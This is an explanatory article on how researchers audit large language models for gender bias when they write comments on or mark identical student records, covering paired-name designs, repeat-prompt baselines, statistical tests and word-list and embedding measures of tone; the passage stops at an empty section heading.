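# Gender Bias in AI Assessments of Identical Student Records

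## How a student's name can enter an AI assessment

Gender bias in AI assessment is a systematic difference in how an AI system scores or describes people of different genders when their work is the same. Researchers look for it by submitting the same piece of work or school record several times, changing only the name. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. Teachers use them to draft comments and reports and, less often, to mark. Psychologists and economists have run similar comparisons on human teachers and employers since at least the 1970s, and their results do not all favour one gender.

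An invented example will serve throughout. A 14-year-old has a B+ in mathematics, an A− in English and a B in science, and has attended 96% of lessons. The teacher's note reads: "Asks good questions. Works well in a group. Two lab reports late this term." The teacher pastes this record into a chatbot and asks for a short end-of-term comment, once with the name Emily at the top and once with the name James. The replies, also invented, are these:

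> Emily has had a lovely term and is a pleasure to teach. Her grades are strong, she asks thoughtful questions and she is a supportive member of any group. Two lab reports were late, so a little more care with deadlines would be wonderful to see.

> James has had a strong term. His grades are good, he asks sharp questions and he works effectively in a group. Two lab reports were late. He needs to plan ahead and meet his deadlines.

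Both comments cover the grades, the questions, the group work and the late reports, and both include a request for better timekeeping. Emily's emphasizes how pleasant she is and softens the complaint with encouragement, while James's is brisker and gives him direct instructions. A parent who received only one of them would notice nothing odd. The difference doesn't prove anything about gender, since the chatbot might have written two equally different comments if it had been given Emily's name both times.

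### How a model arrives at a comment

An LLM produces text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Software splits the prompt into tokens, and the model uses them to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Each time, the probabilities depend on all the text so far, including the student's name.

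A name-conditioned difference is a systematic change in a model's output when only the person's name changes. Suppose, as an invented example, that the probability of "pleasure" after the words "is a" is 0.30 when the name at the top of the record is Emily and 0.22 when it is James. A teacher comparing one comment for each name could easily miss this difference or see the reverse. Over a thousand comments for each name, the word would appear there about 80 more times for Emily.

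The random draw is also the main reason the same prompt gives varying replies. The temperature setting controls how often the draw departs from the likeliest token. Even at the lowest setting, tiny numerical differences in how a company's servers process requests can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely, and one changed word early on alters everything that follows. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, fault an earlier comparison of LLM replies for not accounting for this variation. A paired-name audit, the standard test, therefore has to check whether Emily's comments differ from James's by more than repeated sets of Emily's comments differ from each other.

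The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, an algorithm works through a very large collection of text, repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually comes next becomes slightly more probable. If the collection describes girls and boys in different words, a name helps predict the words that follow it, and the model can learn to use a name like Emily this way without anyone writing a rule about it. In post-training, the developer uses examples, ratings and rules to shape the model's behaviour further, so that it can answer a teacher's request with a school report. Either stage may widen or narrow a gap between names.

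### How the name gets in

In the example the teacher types the name, and this is probably common. Wespieser, in *From novelty to normal*, reports that teachers in England rely mainly on general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, which receive whatever the teacher pastes. The name may also appear at the top of a scanned essay or in a file name. School software can supply it too. When a teacher clicks a button to generate a comment, a digital mark book can add the student's details to a stored prompt and send it to a model, and the teacher may never see that prompt. Wespieser adds that four in five teachers use Outlook and over one in five use Gmail, so most schools already work in Microsoft or Google systems that include AI functions.

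A name is one gender cue, meaning anything in the input that suggests gender. Other examples are a "she" in the teacher's note and an essay that begins "As the only girl in the robotics club". Du and colleagues point out that teachers may pass on such information deliberately or inadvertently, through the background they put in the prompt or through the essay text. The most direct cue is an explicit label, such as "The student is female".

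The clearest recent US figures on how many teachers do this come from Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), a probability sample of 545 teachers interviewed in April and May 2026. Of these teachers, 62% had used AI for their work. Among those users, 15% (about 9% of all teachers) had used it for grading or written feedback on student work, and 41% (about a quarter of all teachers) had used it for communicating with parents or writing reports. The task in the Emily and James example therefore appears much more common than AI marking, although the survey does not separate reports from emails home.

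International figures are older but similar. According to the OECD, about a third of teachers in its 2024 survey, TALIS, used AI for work, and a quarter of those, or roughly one teacher in twelve, used it to assess or mark. Euronews (2025) reports that 31% of the AI-using teachers in that survey generated text for student feedback or messages to parents. In England, Wespieser reports that 39% of teachers who used AI in November and December 2025 used it for school reports, and 55% did in primary schools. Wespieser also reports that 46% used AI for marking but concludes that most use is outside marking, so the 46% figure deserves little weight. US surveys do not all agree either. Du and colleagues cite one in which a quarter of teachers had used generative AI to assess student work, well over twice the share implied by the Ipsos figures.

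Brenan (2026), in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, reports that 59% of US school educators used AI tools last year. Langreo (2026), in *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*, reports that educators' use has held steady over the past year. Ash and Senseman, in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, found that 58% of 2,069 US public-school teachers surveyed in February and March 2026 received no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback. Du and colleagues refer to a tendency among teachers to forward AI feedback to students with minimal changes, which can pass the model's tone on to students.

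### Score, criticism, tone and prediction

A name can change one part of an assessment without changing the others. The score is the mark or rating. The content of the criticism is what the comment says is wrong and how it tells the student to fix it. If Emily's comment had left out the lab reports, she would have missed information that James received. Tone is how the comment addresses and describes the student, including its warmth, praise and directness. A prediction concerns the student's future, such as whether to recommend the advanced class. The two invented comments differ only in tone, so an audit that compared only marks would find no difference between them.

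Human teachers can mark answers without detectable bias and still rate students' ability differently depending on their names. In *Teachers' Bias Against the Mathematical Ability of Female, Black, and Hispanic Students*, Copur-Gencturk, Cimpian and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned names that signalled gender and race to 18 mathematical solutions and asked 390 teachers to evaluate them. The teachers showed no detectable bias in judging whether the solutions were correct. However, their ratings of students' ability differed by name when answers were partly correct or incorrect, according to the university's account in USC Today. White teachers rated boys' ability above girls', and teachers of all backgrounds rated students with white-sounding names above those with Black- or Hispanic-sounding ones.

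Gender bias in predictions and recommendations can also differ from gender bias in scores. Writing in The Conversation, researchers describe an experiment in which teachers at schools with virtually no Black students were more likely to recommend white boys than white girls for gifted-programme testing, even when their answers were identical. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2025), in *Name of Thrones*, found a comparable split in an LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They gave it only names, with no student records, and asked it to predict school maths scores and suggest hourly pay for research assistants. It predicted scores 0.6 to 2.0 points higher for girls in all five ethnic groups tested, but suggested significantly lower pay for girls in four of them, by 20 to 50 cents an hour. Because the model had only names to go on, the result shows that it holds these associations but gives little indication of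 how much they would persist with a full record in the prompt.

### What happened when people were the judges

In the best-known experiment of this type, reported in *Science faculty's subtle gender biases favor male students*, Moss-Racusin and colleagues (2012) sent 127 science faculty a student's application for a job as laboratory manager. Half saw the name John and half saw Jennifer. The faculty rated John higher on competence, hireability and how much he deserved mentoring, by more than 0.6 standard deviations each time, and proposed a higher salary for him.

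Honeycutt, Careem, Lewis and colleagues repeated the experiment three times with the original materials in *Are STEM Faculty Biased Against Female Applicants?* and found a smaller bias in the opposite direction, in favour of Jennifer. A blog post by one of the four researchers, *REVERSAL*, gives the combined sample as about 1,100 faculty from 55 institutions. The post is openly polemical, but the study's design protects the finding from that researcher's opinions, because the journal accepted the plan before anyone collected data and the team included people who expected the original result to replicate. The replications came about a decade after the original experiment, so attitudes may also have changed.

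Other work on academic hiring tends to agree with the replication. In *Women have substantial advantage in STEM faculty hiring*, Ceci and Williams (2015) describe their earlier experiment, in which faculty preferred a woman to an identically qualified man. When they then made one candidate slightly weaker, faculty chose the stronger one, whether a man or a woman. The earlier experiment had 873 participants, and *Illuminating systematic differences in no job offers for STEM doctoral recipients* contrasts it with many small experiments that found bias against hypothetical female applicants.

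*Discrimination in grading* (Zanga and De Gioannis, 2023), a review of 37 studies of primary and secondary schools, is the best available synthesis on teachers' grading. Of these studies, 57% tested for gender bias, and 52% of that group found it; the rest found none, or found it only under particular conditions. On average the bias favoured girls. The exceptions were all experiments. In one from 1984, 80 teachers gave boys higher grades for a science test. In another, from 1974, 96 teachers favoured boys, but only among students the researchers had depicted as unattractive. The review counts studies and does not pool their effects, so an experiment with 80 teachers counts as much as a national data set. It also leaves out unpublished work, where null results are more common.

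Much of the evidence that favours girls comes from a different design, which compares the grades teachers give to students they know with anonymous test scores for the same students. Otten (2026), in *Gender Differences in Teacher Grading Across School Subjects*, does this for German ninth-graders, with between 31,590 and 49,548 students per subject, and estimates

Y = α + βF + γN + δ(F × N) + ε

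where Y is a student's result in standard deviations, F is 1 for a girl, and N is 1 for a teacher's grade and 0 for the anonymous test. The coefficient β is then girls' lead on the anonymous test, and δ is how much that lead grows when the teacher does the grading. In mathematics β is −0.16 and δ is 0.24: girls score below boys on the test and slightly above them (by 0.08) in the teacher's grades. Across six subjects δ runs from 0.07 in biology to 0.27 in German, always in girls' favour. Among teachers with less than two years' experience it reaches 0.46 in mathematics.

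Otten interprets δ cautiously, because German grades include oral participation and teachers may be rewarding effort or good behaviour that written tests don't measure. A girl who hands in all her homework and a boy who doesn't are not identical students, even if their test scores are the same. Experiments avoid this problem by using identical work, but their results are less consistent. Nennstiel and Gilgen (2024), in *Does chubby Can get lower grades than skinny Sophie?*, list a dozen countries where girls get better grades than boys with equal test scores, along with experiments that found either bias against girls in maths and science or no bias. *The gender achievement gap in grades and standardised tests* cites a review of 13 studies in which only two found no bias against boys; in both, researchers had assigned the student's gender to the exam, as in an experiment. Submitting the same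 record as Emily's and then as James's is an experiment of this kind, so the large German gap is a poor guide to its result.

Most of this research concerns marks rather than written feedback, which LLMs now draft. One of the closest human precedents for feedback is a very small study, *The influence of student gender on the assessment of undergraduate student work* (Birch, Batten and Batey, 2015), which asked 12 lecturers to mark the same essay. Six believed that Natasha Brown had written it and six that James Smith had. The researchers sorted the comments under six headings, such as structure and use of sources, and found no discernible difference in their number, content or presentation. This is weak evidence against bias, because with six markers in each group, a conventional significance test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is about 1.8 standard deviations, several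 times larger than any in the German data. Detecting a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation would have required about 250 lecturers in each group. With an LLM, a researcher can collect a thousand comments on one essay under each name in an afternoon.

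## How a paired-name audit works

To find out how a model treats girls and boys, a researcher has to submit many student records, each under both girls' and boys' names. Many records are needed because even a thousand comments on one essay would show only how the model treats that essay. Researchers had long used this method on human employers. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) proposed using it to audit LLMs and tried it on applications for teaching jobs in a large American school district.

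A paired-name audit estimates the average name-conditioned difference:

Δ = (1/N) Σᵢ [Yᵢ(F) − Yᵢ(M)]

N is the number of records. Yᵢ(F) is the output for record i, such as a mark, averaged over the girls' names in the study and over repeated replies. Yᵢ(M) is the same average for the boys' names. A positive Δ means the same work gets a higher mark with a girl's name on it. For a yes-or-no decision, Y is the probability of a yes. For a comment, Y is a count or score based on its wording.

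The formula assumes that only the name differs between the two versions of a record. Pronouns often break this assumption. If the teacher's note read "She asks good questions", the researcher would have to write "he" for James and would then be measuring the name and the pronoun together. The note in the Emily and James record has no pronouns, so it avoids this problem. The instruction, the model version and the temperature also have to match, and each request needs a fresh conversation so that the model's input never includes the same record under the other name. Companies sometimes update their models without notice. A researcher who collected every Emily reply in March and every James reply in April could mistake an update for a gender gap, so it is safer to send the two versions in random order over the same period.

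### Choosing records and names

The records should resemble what a teacher would paste into a model, and they should allow the assessment to go up or down, since a model can't raise a perfect mark. Auditors have to remove details that reveal gender, such as a place on the girls' football team. Writing many different records is harder than sending many requests. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3), but they had only 12 base profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and they acknowledge that this limits how far their results generalize.

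Next the researcher builds a pool of names for each gender. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, combined three published name lists with US Social Security data on the gender of people with each name. From each list they kept the 50 names most strongly associated with each combination of race and gender. Other researchers have asked a language model for names. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) did this, then asked human raters which race and gender most people would associate with each full name. The raters' answers mostly matched the intended ones. Without such a check, the lists can include ambiguous names. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, found five, including Jordan and Taylor, in ChatGPT's lists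 of 110 names per gender.

One name per gender can't support a claim about gender. Suppose a researcher submits a thousand records as Emily's and again as James's, and Emily's marks average 0.1 points higher. The model may favour girls, or it may favour the name Emily for some reason of its own, such as the novelist who bore it. More records would not settle the matter. If individual names shift the mark by amounts with a standard deviation of τ, and the study has K names per gender, these quirks alone give the measured gap a standard deviation of

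τ × √(2/K)

however many records there are. With τ at 0.1 points, that is 0.14 points for one name per gender, more than the gap itself, and 0.02 points for fifty. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, criticize earlier audits for using one name per group. They used two, which is enough to reveal a disagreement between names but not to estimate τ with any precision.

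The quirks of individual names may be small, but only a study with several names can establish this. When Vohra and Ravikiran left out each of their 40 names in turn, no main result moved by more than 0.02 standard deviations. Tonneau and colleagues compared three lists with few names in common and found that the models' responses correlated at about 0.99.

An audit should also pair each name with each record equally often. Vohra and Ravikiran found that they had accidentally broken this rule in a side experiment on the wording of the prompt. The applications they had given Black names were weaker to begin with, with a baseline rating of 2.96 out of 5, against 3.39 for those with White names. Under one version of the prompt, Black applicants seemed to be rated 0.32 standard deviations lower because of their names. When the researchers assigned the names evenly across applications, the difference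 was +0.01.

### The repeat-prompt baseline

The repeat-prompt baseline measures random variation between replies by sending the same prompt more than once and comparing the outputs. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a clinical agent, an LLM that works through a patient's case in several steps. The agent ran 16 invented cases ten times each, and its decision differed in 8.7% of the pairs of identical runs. The rate was 2.2% for escalation to intensive care and 17.9% for a warning about controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Setting the temperature to zero removed the variation in three of the four models the researchers ran locally, but the answers of a model on a company's servers still varied.

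So if swapping Emily for James changes 9% of a model's recommendations for the advanced class, the name may have had no effect at all. Subtracting the baseline from the 9% is not a good remedy either. Let p(F) and p(M) be the probabilities that the model recommends a particular student under a girl's and a boy's name. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, with one reply under each, the probability that the two replies differ is

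½[2p(F)(1 − p(F)) + 2p(M)(1 − p(M))] + (p(F) − p(M))²

The rate at which replies differ between the two names equals the average of the two repeat-prompt baselines plus the square of the gender gap, so a moderate gap barely changes it. Suppose the model recommends a borderline student 60% of the time as Emily and 50% of the time as James. Repeating the same prompt produces different replies 48% of the time for Emily and 50% of the time for James. Changing the name produces different replies 50% of the time, only one percentage point above the average baseline, despite the ten-point gap. A signed test makes the gap easier to detect because it counts the changes in each direction. In 30% of pairs only Emily gets the recommendation, and in 20% only James does. A few hundred records like this one would be enough to detect the imbalance.

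Repeating the prompt is not a sufficient baseline, because LLMs also react to changes of wording that have no bearing on the answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%, which is statistically indistinguishable. They therefore argue that paraphrases should serve as a second baseline. Real effects can still show up against this stricter standard. With the same method, they found a clear gender bias in how models matched biographies to occupations.

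### Comparing and testing

The comparison takes place within each record. The researcher subtracts the mark under a boy's name from the mark under a girl's name and averages these differences over all records. Suppose, as an invented example, that the marks are out of 20, the mean difference is 0.12 points and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.9. The t-value is the mean difference divided by its standard error. With 200 records it is

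t = 0.12 / (0.9 / √200) ≈ 1.9

which falls just short of the conventional threshold of about 1.97. The 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 0.25. With 800 records the standard error halves, t rises to about 3.8 and the interval narrows to between 0.06 and 0.18. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, and so is the size of the gap, which would rarely matter to a single student.

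Pairing makes a gap as small as 0.12 points detectable. Suppose marks have a standard deviation of 2 points across records, and the two marks for each record correlate at 0.9. The differences between paired marks then have a standard deviation of 2 × √(2 × 0.1), or about 0.9 points. A researcher who instead put girls' names on 200 records and boys' names on 200 others would have to detect the same gap amid all the variation between students, and would get a t-value of only 0.6.

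Four replies to each of 200 records produce 800 differences but only 200 pieces of student work, so a test that treats the differences as 800 independent observations overstates the evidence. Averaging each record's replies before the test avoids this problem and reduces random noise, but for the same number of requests, new records always give at least as much precision.

An audit that covers several subjects, models and outputs will find some gaps by chance. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, covering gender as well as race, of which about two would look significant at the usual 5% threshold even if no real gaps existed. After a standard correction for multiple comparisons, none of the 36 remained significant. To test what their method could detect, they planted artificial gaps in the medical triage rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48 and one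 of 0.25 as 0.19, but couldn't distinguish the estimate for a gap of 0.10 from zero. Their ratings of single applications were more sensitive. A null result means little without such a check. Young and Matthews also found no difference that survived correction, but in the first of their two studies they could not exclude gaps of around 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids, and they call this "no detected difference, not proof of none".

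### Two candidates in one prompt

Some audits show the model two candidates together and ask it to choose one, so the order in which they appear can affect the result. Rozado gave 22 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, pairs of CVs for the same profession. The models chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time. If the woman had always been listed first, a model with this order bias would have appeared to prefer women by 27 percentage points, even if it ignored gender. Rozado therefore submitted every pair twice, swapping the names the second time, so that each gender appeared equally often in each position and on each CV.

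The swap removes this distortion from the average, but it can't reveal how gender would have affected choices that the order decided. A model that always picked the first candidate would pick women exactly half the time, whatever gender bias it might otherwise have shown. Vohra and Ravikiran found a weaker position effect in the newer models they tested, where being listed first was worth 0.11 places in a ranking of four. That was about twice the largest demographic gap on the same measure, although the difference between the two could be due to chance. A teacher who asks a model to rank a whole class from an alphabetical list faces the same problem, because the same students come first every time.

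### What changes along with the name

A name suggests more than gender. Many British readers would guess that Beatrice and Kyle come from different social classes, Doris and Jayden sound several generations apart, and most names hint at race or nationality. If the girls' pool leans towards one class and the boys' pool towards another, a class difference will show up in the results as a gender gap. Researchers can reduce the problem by matching the pools on race, decade of birth and popularity, but they can't remove it entirely because no girl's name has an exact male counterpart.

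The model may also process the names differently regardless of what they mean, because software splits rarer names into several tokens. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) tested 60 names from audits of this kind on a search model, and 44 of them split into more than one token. As controls, it compared names with others from the same group, matched some pairs for frequency, and replaced Emily with invented strings such as "Zephyrox". If a nonsense word changes the output as much as a boy's name does, the researcher has little reason to attribute the name's effect to gender.

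Yang and colleagues describe every edit of this kind as a compound treatment, because changing a student's gender in a text means changing words, and the words have effects of their own. The choice of cue can therefore change the conclusion. Tonneau and colleagues sent 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2, signalling the user's gender by name, by explicit label or through an earlier conversation. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave gender gaps in opposite directions. The direction of the gap for names never contradicted the majority of the cues, which is some reassurance about using them. Even so, an audit of names may not predict what would happen if the teacher wrote "The student is female".

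### A large audit of résumés

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit in which the name was only one of several things that changed. The researchers took 2,484 anonymized résumés from a public data set and made twelve versions of each, a female and a male one for each of six racial or ethnic groups. The candidate's past jobs, qualifications and skills stayed the same across versions. Five models read all the versions: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B. All date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-3.5 is now retired. Each model acted once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior HR expert, and in each role it estimated a salary, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation. The design called for 1,490,400 requests.

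When told to consider the entire profile, all five models gave the male versions a higher average salary estimate in both roles. The gap ranged from $756 to $2,715 a year, or 0.98% to 2.82% of the average for the female versions. This was 0.12 to 0.37 times the standard deviation of the male–female differences across résumés; the invented example above, at 0.13, would be near the bottom of that range. The gap favoured the male versions in all 48 ways of analysing the data that the researchers tried. When they told the models to use only the name, the gap grew in eight of the ten combinations of model and role, although the models still received the whole résumé and the instruction itself may have drawn attention to the name.

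The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The highest figure, 2.82%, comes from Llama in the senior expert role. A third of those versions came from a second run, in which the gap averaged $4,640, compared with $1,797 in the first. For DeepSeek in the same role, the researchers generated the Arab female versions separately from the Arab male ones, and the gap for that group was $3,225, about twice as large as for any other group. Such differences can arise when everything else is not held fixed, so Keita and colleagues report these cases separately.

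The more serious problem is that the male and female versions were worded differently. In one résumé, the female version introduced Mrs. Nancy Wright (she/her), a "sympathetic" professional and "project director" whose colleagues found her caring and supportive. The male version introduced Mr. Daniel Hill (he/him), a "strong" professional and "business leader" whose colleagues found him strategic and driven. Some of these phrases could reasonably affect pay. Only male versions could include "senior manager" or "board committee chair", and only female versions could include "team lead". When both versions happened to include "business leader", the gap still favoured men in all ten combinations but was statistically clear in only six, and the adjectives still differed.

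Keita and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up experiment on 300 of the résumés, in White and Black versions, with the four models still available. They separated the identity header (name, honorific and pronouns) from the gender-coded descriptors and tested all four combinations, including a male header with female-coded words and a female header with male-coded words. The table gives the effect on the salary estimate, as a percentage of the average for the original female versions. A positive figure means the estimate was higher with the male header or the male-coded words.

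| Role and model | Male header, same descriptors | Male-coded descriptors, same header | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular recruiter, GPT-4o mini | −0.41* | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| Regular recruiter, DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Regular recruiter, Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Regular recruiter, Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |
| Senior expert, GPT-4o mini | −0.19* | +1.49 | +1.29 |
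| Senior expert, DeepSeek | +0.45* | +1.51 | +1.96 |
| Senior expert, Llama | +1.99 | +1.68 | +3.67 |
| Senior expert, Mistral | +0.47* | +2.85 | +3.32 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero after correction.

The descriptors raised the estimate in all eight cases, and the header raised it in four. In those four, the header accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. The header combines "Mr.", "he/him" and the name, so this result doesn't show what changing Emily to James alone would do. In a smaller test of GPT-4o mini on eight résumés, the estimated effect of names and pronouns was $63 in men's favour, with a confidence interval from −$563 to +$729. That interval includes zero, but also effects large enough to account for most of that model's gap in the main experiment.

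The written recommendations are closer to a teacher's comment. In every model and both roles, they used more words for warmth about the female versions and more words for drive and assertiveness about the male ones. Most of this difference came from repeating descriptors already in the résumé. When the follow-up experiment held the descriptors equal, the header had a detectable effect in only one of 16 comparisons, where the male header led to fewer assertive words.

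Male and female versions of the same résumé shared few of their top five job titles, but so did two lists from an identical prompt in a small GPT-4o mini test. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap in that test was 0.517 between the two lists from the identical prompt and 0.527 between a male and a female list. Without this baseline, the low overlap between male and female versions could be mistaken for strong evidence of different treatment. In the main experiment, the top title was a managerial job 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for male versions, and "senior manager" in the male wording may explain that difference.

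### What the method leaves out

Audits measure how models reply to a researcher's prompts, which usually contain much less than a teacher's. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed their models to return only whole numbers. In a school, the software may add a long stored prompt, the chat may already contain other students' records, and the teacher may rewrite the model's comment before anyone else reads it.

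Models may also respond differently if the prompt looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models earlier requests and asked what each one was for. When a request contained four copies of one application under four names, 89% of the answers described it as a test of fairness or bias, but none did when it contained a single application. (The models picked "fairness test" far more often when it was on a list of options, even for prompts with no demographic contrast.) Submitting one record at a time, as a teacher would, therefore seems to avoid much of this problem.

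A paired-name audit can't show what inside the model causes a gap in the outputs. Pretraining, post-training or the way a name splits into tokens could each produce the same 0.12-point gap. Rozado leaves the question open, and Gaebler and colleagues offer post-training only as a hypothesis. Asking the model to explain its mark doesn't settle the question, because the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model arrived at the mark. An average can also hide gaps that cancel out. If a model marked girls down in physics and up in English by the same amount, Δ would be zero.

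The largest omission in a paired-name audit of schoolwork may be writing style. Swapping the name keeps the essay the same, but girls and boys may choose different topics and write differently, and a model could respond to those differences even without a name. Young and Matthews cite research in which nine models could infer demographic identity from the prose of résumés without names. Tonneau and colleagues found that dialect can affect a model's advice even when the model doesn't identify the user's group. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from prompts in African American English, yet its advice shifted more with dialect than that of the other two models. This evidence concerns race, and gendered styles may have weaker effects. To test those effects, a researcher would need real, equally good essays by girls and boys, and would first have to find a judge of quality who was not influenced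 by the style.

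## How differences in tone are measured

An auditor can subtract James's mark from Emily's, but must convert the comments on their records into numbers before comparing them, and researchers have no agreed scale for this. One comment can be warmer but vaguer than another, and it is not obvious which helps the student more. The difference may also be something the model left out, and the remaining text may look normal. Researchers have used several measures, and each can miss differences that another would catch.

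### Distinctive words

One approach is to pool all the comments about girls and all the comments about boys, then find the words whose use differs most. *Fightin’ Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) 
used US senators' speeches on abortion to show that the obvious ways of ranking the words work badly. Ranking by the difference between the two parties' rates of use put "to" and "the" at the top, because the rates of very common words vary most by chance. Ranking by the ratio of the parties' odds of using each word put rare words at the top. Republicans' odds of using "April" were 7.4 times the Democrats', a higher ratio than for "baby" (5.4).

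Their remedy combines a log-odds ratio, a prior and a standard error. For each word,

δ = ln[(y_F + α) / (n_F + α₀ − y_F − α)] − ln[(y_M + α) / (n_M + α₀ − y_M − α)]

z ≈ δ / √[1/(y_F + α) + 1/(y_M + α)]

Here y_F and y_M are the number of times the word appears in the girls' and boys' comments, and n_F and n_M are the total numbers of words. The prior adds α imaginary uses of the word to each group, and α₀ is the sum of α over all words in the vocabulary.

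Suppose a model writes 100,000 words about girls and 100,000 about boys, and uses "love" 90 times for girls and 45 times for boys. Ignoring the prior, the log-odds ratio δ is about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Its standard error is √(1/90 + 1/45), or about 0.18, so z is about 3.8, well above the conventional threshold of 1.96. With a fifth as much text and counts of 18 and 9, δ would be the same, but z would be about 1.7, below the threshold.

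The prior matters most for rare words. Without the prior, a word that appears three times for girls and never for boys has an infinite log-odds ratio. In what Monroe and colleagues call an informative Dirichlet prior, α is proportional to how common the word is in a larger body of text. If "love" gets 10 imaginary uses, its z falls only slightly, to 3.6. The rare word gets about 0.2 imaginary uses, which brings its log-odds ratio down to 2.7 and its z to 1.2, so it is no longer on the list.

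*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) applied this method to text written by LLMs, and *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) applied it to LLM feedback on 600 school essays. *Marked Pedagogies* kept words that appeared at least 30 times and had a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96. The words more typical of feedback to students labelled female included "love", "I", "we" and "you". Deleting function words before the analysis, a common practice, would have removed the three pronouns.

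Making a word list requires few assumptions about what to look for, but the list ignores context. It counts "love" the same way in "I love your opening," which is praise, and "I would love to see more evidence," which is criticism. The lists also depend on the assignment. For race and gender labels, Tan and colleagues found that the top words from their two essay topics overlapped by only 24% to 38%, although many of the words that differed were near-synonyms. The formula also treats every use of a word as independent evidence, so using "love" four times in one comment inflates z. Counting the comments that contain the word avoids this problem.

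### The share of marked words

Tan and colleagues then used their lists to score feedback. They took the 20 words most typical of feedback under a given label, which they call marked words, and calculated

C = 100 × (marked words in the feedback) / (all counted words in the feedback)

The counted words exclude function words and words about the essay topic. If three of a comment's 50 counted words are on the list, the score C is 6%. The score combines many small shifts in wording that might each be too weak to detect alone. It differed by about 0.9 percentage points between feedback to students labelled female and feedback to students labelled male, or one extra listed word in every 108 counted words.

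Using a word list to score the same feedback it was built from exaggerates the gap. With a vocabulary of 1,000 equally common words, 100,000 words of feedback for each gender, and no real difference, the 20 words that happened to lean furthest towards girls would still make the marked-word share about 0.7 percentage points higher in the girls' feedback. Tan and colleagues scored the same feedback they built their lists from, but they had more text than this and required a word to be significant for more than one model, so chance probably accounts for much less of their gap. An auditor can avoid the problem by building the list from feedback on half the essays and scoring feedback on the other half. Tan and colleagues also avoided it in another comparison, which used the lists built from explicit labels to score new feedback generated from names alone.

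### Distance between embeddings

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Du and colleagues used one that produces 3,072 numbers for each text. They measured the difference between two comments mainly by cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖)

The distance between two texts, each represented as a list of numbers, is 1 minus a fraction. The numerator is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the denominator is the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the distance is 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. Identical texts have a distance of zero. Unlike a word count, this measure can detect a change in phrasing even when none of the expected words appear.

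A permutation test shuffles the gender labels to estimate how large a distance chance alone would produce. Du and colleagues calculated the average distance between the two sets of comments, then pooled the comments. They split the pool at random into two new sets 5,000 times, calculating the average distance each time. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles whose result is at least as far from the average across all shuffles as the real result is. If 50 of the 5,000 shuffles are at least that far away, p is 0.01.

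When Du and colleagues shuffled the comments, they mixed those on different essays. Two comments on the same essay should be closer together than comments on two different essays. Yet when GPT-5 mini, a model from 2025, commented twice on the same unaltered essays, the average distance was 0.1610, almost the same as the shuffled average of 0.1612. Du and colleagues take this to mean that random variation does not explain their results, but it may instead mean that their calculation did not keep comments on the same essay together.

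A safer design collects at least two comments on each essay under each name and calculates

D = d(F, M) − ½[d(F, F′) + d(M, M′)]

where d(F, M) is the average distance between a girl's and a boy's comment on the same essay, and the other two terms are repeat-prompt baselines. The auditor then shuffles the labels only among comments on the same essay. One comment under each name would not be enough, because swapping the labels of a single pair leaves its distance unchanged.

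Even a well-designed test of distance shows only that the texts differ. D would be the same if Emily's and James's comments were swapped, so it can't show whom the difference favours. Part of the distance may also come from the names and pronouns in the comments, unless the auditor first replaces them with neutral placeholders. To find out how the comments differed, Du and colleagues chose examples from the groups that were furthest apart and had two researchers read them independently. Such examples help describe a difference but make it look larger than it typically is.

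### Dictionaries and ratios

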